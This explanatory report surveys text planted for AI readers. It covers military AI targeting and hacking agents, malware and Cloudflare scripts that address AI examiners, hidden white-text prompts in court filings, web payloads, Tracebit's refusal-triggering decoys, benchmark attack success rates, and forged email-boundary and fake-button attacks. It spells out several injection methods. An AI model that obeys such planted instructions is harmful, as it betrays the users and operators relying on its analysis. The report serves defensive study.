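Shoker and Dorsey's article on the law of armed conflict, *Testing the Limits*, gives other figures for the war with Iran. The United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day there, and its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These numbers measure different things, but by any of them officers had a great many decisions to approve.

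*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how a decision to strike a target might be made with the help of AI. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and social media posts, and gives analysts a ranked list of targets with its sources, its confidence in each and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the options.

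People approve every step in this example, but they choose from a list the system has drawn up. If a planted instruction made the system ignore a depot, the depot would not be on the list and the commander would not be asked about it. Human approval works better against a false target, because someone sees it and can question it.

An officer needs time to question a target that an AI system recommends. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. At that speed, one officer would need about 28 hours to check 5,000 targets. At ten minutes each, which is still short for comparing a report with its sources, the same work would take about 70 officers a 12-hour shift. An article from Georgia Tech describes Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems used in the Gaza war, as decision support, with people making the final choice.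 People do make that choice under the procedure, but in 20 seconds they can do little more than confirm that the entry looks normal.

Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, argues that an operator can check whether a model has recognised a tank by looking at the image, but cannot check its account of what the enemy intends. His trust in that account therefore depends almost entirely on how well it agrees with his own experience, which Pfaff warns can reinforce existing biases. This also helps a deceiver who plants a story that the target already finds likely, as the Mincemeat planners did with Greece.

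A strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: people missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information. Some critics blamed AI, but former officials and others familiar with the bombing told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault. No one planted anything in this case, but a planted instruction that made an AI system leave out such a note could have the same result.

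The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, cover weapons that select or attack targets with little or no human control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. They want it to require a named person to be accountable for each engagement that relies on such software, and they want the military to log how a system reached its result. The logs would help most against planted text, because an investigator could find which document the system had read just before its output changed.

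### Systems meant to act

Agent Network is one of seven flagship projects in Hegseth's strategy. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes it as an effort to build and test AI agents that help commanders run battles and make decisions. It covers work from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Agents may only advise on campaign plans, and while carrying out the kill chain suggests a larger role, the description does not make clear which steps an agent would take by itself or who would approve them.

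Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that since large language models appeared, developers have advertised systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

Under an Army Cyber Command programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, AI agents would enter an enemy network, find targets, copy themselves onto other devices, disable or delete what they were sent to attack and then erase themselves. Sam Biddle of The Intercept found the plans in documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. Operators could set in advance what and where to attack, but according to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

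If these agents use language models, the enemy could divert them with planted text. Montagu had to get his letters to the Germans and hope that they opened them. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent would come to the enemy's own computers and read what it found there, so the enemy could plant the text in any file. The Army also wants the agents to report back as little as possible, to avoid detection, so it might never learn that a planted line had diverted one.

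Software used by countries other than the United States may also read planted material. Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision support, and Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* studied Chinese military articles, patents and procurement records on generative AI in intelligence work. These sources are good evidence of interest but, as the company acknowledges, do not necessarily represent official policy.

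The models inside these systems can also change. Media reports had linked Anthropic's Claude to American operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after the company refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After such a change, text that a planter tested on the old model may affect the new one differently, and the army's earlier tests may no longer apply.

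### The Chinese ship

In the best-documented case of AI misleading a military reader, nobody is known to have planted the false information. Lillis and Cohen wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) that an intelligence report had circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

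Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the error happened. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo list. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this into a chatbot, which combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

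Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that it came from a chatbot and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The source was in a position to know that the report was false, but whether it almost started a war depends on how China would have responded to a boarding.

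CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small. If that is right, the weaknesses that researchers find in commercial models probably exist in the military's versions too.

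This whole account comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. The many later articles add no independent support, just as two intelligence reports on the same captured letter do not confirm each other. At least one article, in Homeland Security Newswire, seems to have added a detail. It says the supposed components were on their way to Iran, but the detailed account by Israel National News does not mention that destination.

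The model's error became dangerous because of how people handled it. The analyst did not catch it, and a second use of AI made it look like checked intelligence. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. The Army's 1992 sample form had no entry for a translator's doubts about a letter. The standard report of 2026 seems to have had a similar gap, since its readers did not realise at first that the central claim came from a chatbot.

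One source told CNN that similar mistakes had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, and some officials said the spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster.

Someone planting false information could have caused the same report. The chatbot drew partly on open sources, and anyone can publish a false claim about a ship's cargo. A third country that wanted a clash between Washington and Beijing could have done so without arranging for a document to be captured. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this happened, and CNN's sources blamed the chatbot.

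An investigator could tell the two apart by checking the texts the chatbot had read, but only if the military had kept a record of them. If none of them mentioned nuclear components, the model had made up the claim or misread something. If one did, the investigator would need to find out who wrote it and why.

### Officers' warnings

Liav Caspi, who once served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that an enemy who hides instructions in what a chatbot reads can turn an insider against his own side, to delete records or bias decisions. "It's like having a spy in your ranks," he said. Caspi co-founded Legit Security, which had recently found a weakness of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so he knows the problem directly and also has a commercial interest in it.

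The comparison with a spy is a good one in that the model has whatever access its users have given it, and nobody in the unit has to be careless or disloyal. But unlike a human spy, who stays recruited, a planted instruction usually works only while the model is processing the text that contains it. The planter must get the text read again each time, unless the system stores it or copies it into other files.

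Caspi does not think anyone can fully prevent such attacks, and advises organisations to limit the damage by restricting what an AI assistant can access. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users choose which Army data commercial models may use and keeps that data separate from prompts and outside sources. Caspi compared an attack on such a system to an insider locked in one room, unable to take sensitive information out.

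Restricting a model's access to other files protects secrets better than it protects the judgement of the people who read its summaries. If a planted instruction in captured papers makes the model omit a southern depot, the restriction will not stop the incomplete summary from reaching them.

Other officers were more confident. Andre Slonopas, a Virginia Army National Guard member and former Army cyber officer who uses Ask Sage, trusted the Army's defences and worried more about power plants and small utilities. He described an exercise in September, apparently in 2025, in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" human defenders, although the organisers had left its traffic unencrypted so that they could watch it. The exercise supports his concern for the utilities, but it mainly tested how fast an AI could break into networks, so it is little evidence that Ask Sage can handle a hostile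 document.

Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage after serving as the Air Force's chief software officer, said his company had stopped every attack on it. His claim can only cover the attacks the company noticed, just as the manual's claim that falsified papers were rare could only cover the ones that were detected.

An unnamed military official said that AI translation and imitation let countries, criminals and activists pass themselves off as one another. The official could now write programs in Chinese without speaking the language. Montagu and the CIA both had to ask the supposed author of a planted letter to write it. Someone with a language model may be able to imitate a writer without such help, and an analyst will have less reason to trust a document because it sounds right.

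### What remains secret

None of these warnings cites a military AI system that followed a planted instruction or treated a planted document as genuine. The examples in Defense News involve civilian products. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list misleading inputs and tampered models among the ways an enemy might corrupt a targeting system, but the evidence they cite comes from experiments. Homeland Security Newswire warns of forged documents and uses the Chinese ship to illustrate the danger of mixing data sources, though nobody has shown any forgery in that case.

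This is weak evidence that it has never happened. An army that discovered such a plant would have good reasons to keep quiet, and so would whoever planted it. Montagu's 1953 book, for instance, had to leave out the codebreaking.

The victim may also not know it has been deceived. The error over the Chinese ship came to light because the report was so alarming that aircraft took off and officials looked at it again. A summary that leaves out a depot would not cause such alarm. The mistakes that reach the newspapers are therefore likely to be false alarms, whereas a planter who wants to hide an attack needs the system to miss a real threat.

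It is also unclear whether the 179 data feeds include files from captured phones and laptops. The strategy promises AI at all classification levels but does not specify which models can send messages or change records on secret networks. Shoker and Dorsey complain that developers test their models mainly in controlled settings, and that the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell do not cover support for military decisions. Results from any tests that the armed forces have run themselves on planted text would be the most useful evidence of the danger, but they would also help an enemy learn what works.

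## Text planted for AI readers, 2025–2026

Companies and courts have been more open than armies about text planted for their AI systems, and have disclosed several attempts since June 2025. Malware authors, customers of an internet company, people filing lawsuits and website owners have all written text for AI systems they expected to examine their work. Nobody has shown that any of these texts did what its author wanted. In tests, security researchers have had more success planting text for AI agents that break into computers.

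### Malware that addressed its examiner

Malware is the closest civilian match to captured equipment. An attacker puts it on someone else's computer, and if the victim finds it, analysts take it apart to learn what it does and who made it. Much of this work is slow reading of code, so some analysts now give the code to language models, and sometimes let the models run commands on the analysts' own machines.

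In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message in the sample meant to make any AI system reading the code forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The security company's researchers gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The researchers did not test the cheaper models that a company might use to sort thousands of files.

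The message was clumsy, and the program around it looked half finished. It prepared resources it never used and printed the collected data to the screen. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". Check Point could only guess at the author's motive, which may have been curiosity. The uploader might have been the author, a victim or another researcher.

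The sample also checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, which analysts use to test malware in isolation, and shut down if it was. Malware authors have devised hundreds of such checks since analysts began testing this way. Check Point expects them to put similar effort into evading AI examiners.

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a far more finished program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a group of programs aligned with North Korea, mainly because Apple's malware rules class it with others that SentinelLABS had already linked to that country. If the attribution is right, this is the only case in this section in which a state probably planted the text.

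The malicious code contained 38 false system messages, formatted like those an analyst's own software passes to a model. They claimed that the session had expired, that the memory or disk was full, and that one operation after another had failed. They were meant to make the AI system give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue, rather than declare the code clean. Stopping is a sensible response to an expired session, just as landing was a sensible response to Corona's false fog warnings. An analyst who sees the run fail may blame the software and never look for the cause.

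SentinelLABS published no test of whether the messages worked. It found the program through an update to Apple's built-in malware scanner, which recognises the file by its exact fingerprint, so no AI system had to read the text. The researchers advise people who build AI tools for malware analysis to treat everything in a sample as hostile and, where possible, to keep such text away from the model.

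Whoever wrote each program presumably hoped that nobody would examine it, and included the text as a precaution, much as a tank crew might booby-trap its tank in case it had to abandon it. The British officers who left a false map in an armoured car, by contrast, wanted the enemy to find it.

### The notices at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites, and customers can run small programs on it called Workers. Some customers abuse the service, so Cloudflare uses AI models to help check their code. In March 2026 its threat intelligence team saw a surge in Workers that relayed disguised internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. The notices were comments, which programmers write for human readers and computers skip when running the program.

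The team noticed the script during routine analysis because it contained so many notices. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) gives no count of scripts with a few discreet notices that may have passed undetected. The team then tested what such notices could achieve by adding them to 100 Workers it already knew to be malicious or abusive and asking seven models for a verdict, in 18,400 calls. Cloudflare does not name the models but divides them into cheaper, faster ones and flagship ones.

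An earlier test on extracts of about 1,500 words had suggested that the notices mostly backfired. When the team scattered the notices through whole scripts, the results depended on the model. One cheaper model caught 90 per cent of the scripts without notices, but only 67 per cent when the team added just 20. At 1,000 notices, most models took the repetition as a sign of fraud, and another cheaper model flagged 91 per cent of the scripts. One flagship model hardly reacted to small numbers of notices, but its detection rate rose from 67 to 76 per cent at 1,000.

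Cloudflare also concluded that notices work best when they make up less than 1 per cent of a file. In that range, the models caught 53 per cent of the scripts on average, compared with 67 per cent without notices. When notices made up more than a quarter of the file, the models caught 99 per cent.

This finding probably exaggerates the effect of a few discreet notices, because the same number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file. The group below 1 per cent presumably includes most of the big files, which the models would have missed anyway. They caught nearly all the malicious Workers smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 per cent of those larger than 3 megabytes, whether or not the files contained notices. The cheaper model's fall from 90 to 67 per cent is better evidence, because it was measured on the same scripts with and without notices.

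File size mattered more than anything the team wrote in the notices. In the large files, a few malicious lines sat among thousands of lines of ordinary, widely used code. Some files were too long for a model to process at once, but models also missed malicious lines in files that fitted. Without addressing the AI system, an enemy could hide one fact on a laptop the same way, by filling the disk with genuine manuals. The First Army's five readers had this difficulty with paper in 1944, and judging by Cloudflare's figures, AI models still seem to have it to some extent.

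At 1,000 notices or more, some flagship models returned garbled text or refused to answer. If the surrounding software blocks a script only on a clear verdict of "malicious", a garbled answer lets the script through. SOE made a similar mistake when it accepted radio messages that lacked security checks. Holding any script that does not get a readable verdict would be safer.

All 100 Workers in the study were malicious, so the figures show how many bad scripts a model caught but not how many harmless ones it would have flagged. Some honest programmers write notes for AI tools in their code, and a model that treats every such note as fraud would flag their code too. Cloudflare also cautions that a program inserted the notices, perhaps less subtly than a real attacker would, and that the team had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models.

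Cloudflare's simplest recommendation is to remove all comments before a model reads the code. This is easy, and the examiner loses little because a program runs the same without its comments. Software cannot safely remove any part of a captured letter in this way, since a remark in the margin may be the most valuable thing on the page.

### Hidden text in court filings

A person who files a document in court signs it, so everyone knows where it came from. He doesn't need to stage its discovery, because the judge and the other side have to read it, but he can still hide part of it.

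Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, hid instructions for AI models in a motion for default he filed on 24 July 2026, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. He was suing the New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery business, in Connecticut, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. In tiny white letters on the white page, at the top and bottom of the motion, he told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it.

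According to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026), Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the file on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain himself, and Elliott hid more messages in his next filings. Connecticut's courts do not run AI over filings, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq (2026), so no AI at the courthouse could have followed the hidden instructions. On 6 August, Spader penalised the attempt anyway, noting that Elliott had aimed at "whatever tool any reader might use", which would include any AI system the company's lawyers had.

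He took away Elliott's right to file electronically and told him to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) quotes his explanation that this was the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Elliott could still continue his case and use AI to prepare his filings.

Printing a document and scanning the printout is also a good technical defence. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, explains why the trick can work on a file. With most AI systems, software extracts the characters stored in the file, whatever their colour or size, and passes them to the model instead of an image of the page. Anyone can see what the model receives by copying the whole page into a plain text editor. White letters do not show on a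 printout, so a scan of it will not contain them.

An army could protect its AI systems in the same way, by giving them images of captured pages and keeping the original files for specialists. The images would omit hidden data that an examiner might want, such as earlier drafts or the author's name. The method would also not protect against an instruction in ordinary black type, like the note in the remarks column of the fuel records.

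In Brazil, an AI system did process a petition containing a hidden instruction. A tractor driver had sued the farm that employed him for overtime and other payments in the labour court at Parauapebas, Pará. His two lawyers hid white text in the opening petition telling any AI system to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other instructions.

Brazil's labour courts have an AI tool called Galileu. According to a statement from the regional court that developed it, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, showed the user a prominent alert, and excluded it from processing. The judge then read the passage himself before deciding anything. On 12 May 2026 he fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the sum at stake, about R$84,000 or $16,000.

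Galileu probably did catch the hidden text. Its developers have an interest in reporting its successes, and in Sagin's slightly different account, the court noticed irregularities in the document. But TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, which reports on the ruling itself, also credits Galileu with the alert and the block. Sagin doubts that Brazilian court systems in general filter out hidden text, and thinks they rely mainly on people reviewing what the AI produces.

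It is less clear whom the lawyers were trying to mislead. The judge concluded that they were targeting any AI system used by the defendant or the court. The lawyers denied this. In a statement quoted by O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said the text concerned the reply to the petition, which the other side's lawyers write, and that they had wanted to protect their client from AI. Its wording supports their first claim, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job, not the judge's. But this is a poor excuse, because they would still have been sabotaging the defence.

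If the lawyers were telling the truth, they did not intend the text for Galileu. The farm never filed a defence, so the text could not have affected a reply drafted with AI, and the driver won part of his claim. The judge ruled that the offence was complete once the text was in the filed document, whether or not it did any harm. The bar association in Pará suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they said they would appeal.

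Brazilian judges have found more hidden commands since then. In June a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting them, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Maia (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on government buildings in Brasília.

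Courts disagree about the best protection. A technical note from a judicial research centre in Brazil, CIJMG (2026), calls the judge's own care in using AI the most effective barrier. Such care works well against an absurd answer, but a judge may mistake a weak reply or a one-sided summary for merely mediocre work. Spader thought Connecticut's rule, which requires people to verify what an AI tool produces, does not cover someone who tampers with what goes in.

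According to the Jones Walker article, researchers at the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for lawyers, in December 2025 with a document containing text disguised as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked for the document's quotations, Vincent reproduced the planted text without filtering it, and a false login screen appeared over the conversation. A lawyer who typed in a password would have sent it to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. A filter that looks for commands might well miss such text, because it resembles the quotations the user asked for.

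### Ten texts on the open web

People who plant text on public web pages usually cannot know which AI systems will read it. The security company Forcepoint found ten such texts in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One author, citing copyright, forbade AI systems to answer questions about his page. Another wanted them to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Others tried to make agents delete files, reveal a secret key or send $5,000 through PayPal.

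Forcepoint inferred the writers' aims from the texts and, according to the magazine, identified no agent that had obeyed them. Its list of common warning signs consists of stock phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, so searching for them would most easily find the crudest texts.

### Decoys for AI intruders

Tracebit, a security company, sells decoy passwords, keys and files. Honest users have no reason to open them, so the owner gets an alert when anyone does. *Context bombs*, which Sam Cox (2026) wrote for the company, describes an earlier test of AI agents that break into systems. The strongest took a critical step within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave the defender about eight minutes' warning. Tracebit therefore tried to make a decoy that would stop the agent as well as report it.

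Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a short text, stored as if it were a password, that mentions a subject the developer or provider of an AI model has set the model to refuse. When an agent opened the false password, the text became part of the model's input, and either the model refused to continue or the provider's filter cut it off. The text does not work by misinforming the agent, and in its simplest form it gives no order. Dangerous biology worked best against Western models, and topics politically sensitive in China worked best against Chinese ones. Tracebit often got a stronger effect by adding wording typical of planted instructions.

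Tracebit tested this in an Amazon cloud account with about 300 items, arranged to look like a real firm's, and ten routes of attack deliberately built in. Each agent received a low-level login and orders to do as much as it could without destroying anything. The company scored 152 runs with five models.

| Share of runs in which the agent | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |
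| gained full control of the account | 57% | 5% |
| gained full control and left itself a way back in | 36% | 1% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker in the test, gained full control in 93 per cent of runs without the decoy and in none with it.

The text was hard to write because wording that makes a model refuse when the model has read little else mostly fails once an agent has worked through tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit tested candidates on agents doing routine tasks in a small simulated account and discarded most of them. It could repeat the tests as often as it liked because the models are commercially available, whereas Montagu could not test his documents on Clauss beforehand.

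In Tracebit's comparison, the runs without planted text also had no decoy, so the drop could have come from the presence of a decoy rather than the text in it. The company's later tests make this unlikely. Agents in those tests faced ordinary decoys without planted text and still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs.

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, raised a more serious objection, that the method works only against models trained or filtered to refuse things. He expects more attackers to run models without such limits on their own computers. Tracebit had not tested any such models. It also could not test Anthropic's more powerful Fable model, because that model's safeguards blocked the simulated attacks from the start.

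Of all the cases here, Tracebit's decoy most resembles a wartime plant. The reader is an adversary who is looking for secrets and takes the material from a place where the defender expects a search. A password is more believable in a password store, as Nye's letter was in an official briefcase. By contrast, Elliott could only give his text to a judge who had to read it, and the malware authors would have preferred that nobody read theirs.

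The defender also gets feedback faster than most wartime planters did. The British had to wait for Major Martin's letters to come back, but Tracebit's customers learn at once that somebody has opened the decoy. In the July tests, no agent completed an attack path without setting off an alert. An alert shows only that the agent opened the decoy, so the defender still has to find out whether the text stopped it.

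The text can stop the company's own AI agent, which might open the decoy while looking for a fault. Tracebit suggests choosing subjects that halt models the company does not use, and points out that an agent sent to fetch one particular password has little reason to open the others.

In October Tracebit published a second study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), which is still closer to the old ruses because it relies on false content. It tested nine tricks on seven models in 773 runs, leaving out runs in which a model refused or its provider blocked it. One trick was a forged security report that described the real targets as decoys. With four of the models, agents reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in two of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and left real weaknesses alone, as Montagu had hoped the Germans would disregard Sicily.

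All nine tricks together cut successful runs to 13 out of 70. Eight of those 13 came from the ten runs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, although its runs took an average of 81 minutes instead of nine. Ten runs per model is a small sample, but Tracebit also reports that more capable models are generally harder to deceive. Tracebit expects developers to train new models on data that includes its research.

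A decoy can influence an agent that never opens it. In Tracebit's earlier test, agents warned of possible deception were much less likely to do the worst damage. According to Tracebit's newsletter, OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, that defenders should plant decoys because an attacker who is unsure whether a password is real moves more slowly. An agent that suspects every password will also leave some genuine ones alone, just as the Dutch commander ignored genuine warnings in January 1940.

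Tracebit wrote in July that, as far as it knew, nobody had used such refusal texts for defence before. It credits malware authors with the refusal trick. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) had already proposed the broader idea of turning language models' weaknesses against AI attackers.

The company used its own agents in its own account, and it sells the product that the results support. It has not yet reported stopping a real intruder this way. A real intrusion would also have a person behind it, who could read the agent's log, see which password it had opened last, and send in another agent told to avoid that password. The defender would have had an alert by then, and more than eight minutes to act on it if the second attempt was slow to start.

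## Experiments on how often AI agents obey planted text

People who hid text in malware or court filings each had one real attempt, and most never learned how an AI system responded. Researchers can repeat the same kind of attempt thousands of times in a simulated office and count how often it works. Many use a method that spread from AgentDojo, a set of tests published in 2024 that simulates email, a bank, a workplace chat service, a cloud drive and travel bookings. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job and, in text the agent will read, plants an instruction to do something the user never wanted, such as forwarding a confidential message. A program then checks what the agent did.

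Attack success rates in such tests range from zero to 100 per cent. The rate depends partly on the model, but also on who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and whether the developer's extra protective software was running.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

AI developers publish many of their results in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers two main tests of planted instructions. In one, an automated attacker called GPT-Red invents the attacks. Its success rate per attempt fell from 3.77 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent against Astra.

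For the other test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks collected in its public competitions up to April 2026. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. Fifteen GPT-Red attempts at 0.21 per cent each would give a chance of only about 3 per cent. OpenAI also trains its models, including Astra, against GPT-Red, so the Gray Swan figure is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle a stranger's text.

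A smaller test in the same card more closely resembles a captured message store. An agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that was already filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models found the board in nearly every run. Sol engaged with it in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

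A model's robustness ranking can change with the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates as 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the two less capable GPT-5.6 models. Both did slightly better than Sol on that test, but Sol was the most robust of the three on a Gray Swan benchmark.

That benchmark appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

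| Model | Developer | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Astra's 8.5 per cent does not belong in this table, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. Sol was tested on both, and scored 27.0 per cent on OpenAI's set and 20.0 per cent on Anthropic's. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, while Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's, which suggests that Opus 5 resists planted instructions better than Astra. An independent test of both models on the same attacks would be stronger evidence.

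Anthropic also tests agents that control a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's protective software was in place. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.70 per cent, against 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, by Anthropic's figures. An army that runs a commercial model on its own network may not have that software, in which case the rate without it is the relevant one.

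In the browser tests, extended reasoning did not consistently help models resist planted instructions. Opus 4.8 did worse with it than without it (31.5 against 17.8 per cent), while Opus 5 did slightly better. Resistance did not always increase with capability among the Claude models either. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate without protection, at about 1 per cent.

Google has published less. It gave only relative improvements for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat, so the best figures for its models come from outside tests.

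### An enemy with many attempts

A success rate per attempt describes the risk from an enemy who tries once. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark is 0.2 per cent, so 500 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

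Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an older Anthropic model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. Independent attempts would give 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. The attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, if a model obeys one attempt in ten in half the scenarios and none in the rest, the rate per attempt is 5 per cent, but no number of attempts will succeed in more than half the scenarios.

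How often Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed planted text depended on the task, according to test results reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Protective software reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent.

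Montagu had one body and one briefcase, but someone planting text on a laptop can put a differently worded instruction in each of 500 files with little effort. If the army that captures the laptop uses a commercial model, he can also test the wording on that model beforehand. An agent that works through the whole laptop gives him 500 attempts in an afternoon. If the agent can send messages or change a database, he may need only one to succeed. If it only writes summaries, the instruction has to work in the file, or batch of files, whose contents he wants to keep out of the summary.

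### Forged records

The tests so far measure whether agents obey orders. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues planted no orders and instead forged the information that an agent uses to decide what to trust. The researchers were from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft.

When an agent opens an email, the mail software passes it a record with labelled fields. The software fills in the sender's address itself, so the agent can reasonably rely on it, but the sender writes the body and can put anything there. Punctuation marks the boundaries between the fields. An ordinary program applies the rules of punctuation exactly, whereas a language model infers the boundaries from how the text looks. An attacker can therefore include text in the body that looks like the end of that email and the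 start of another from a trusted colleague, and the model may read the single email as two.

The paper equivalent of this trick would be a captured letter with a fake second capture tag drawn at the bottom and a second letter written beneath it. A translator holding the sheet would see one letter with one real tag. An agent that receives everything as continuous text may treat it as two documents and accept the place, date and owner the forger put on the second tag.

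The researchers tried this on products in everyday use, in three ways:

- A product review on a shopping page contained a fake "read more" button with the reference number of the real purchase button. Agents asked to summarise the reviews clicked it and would have bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random reference numbers that an attacker cannot guess.
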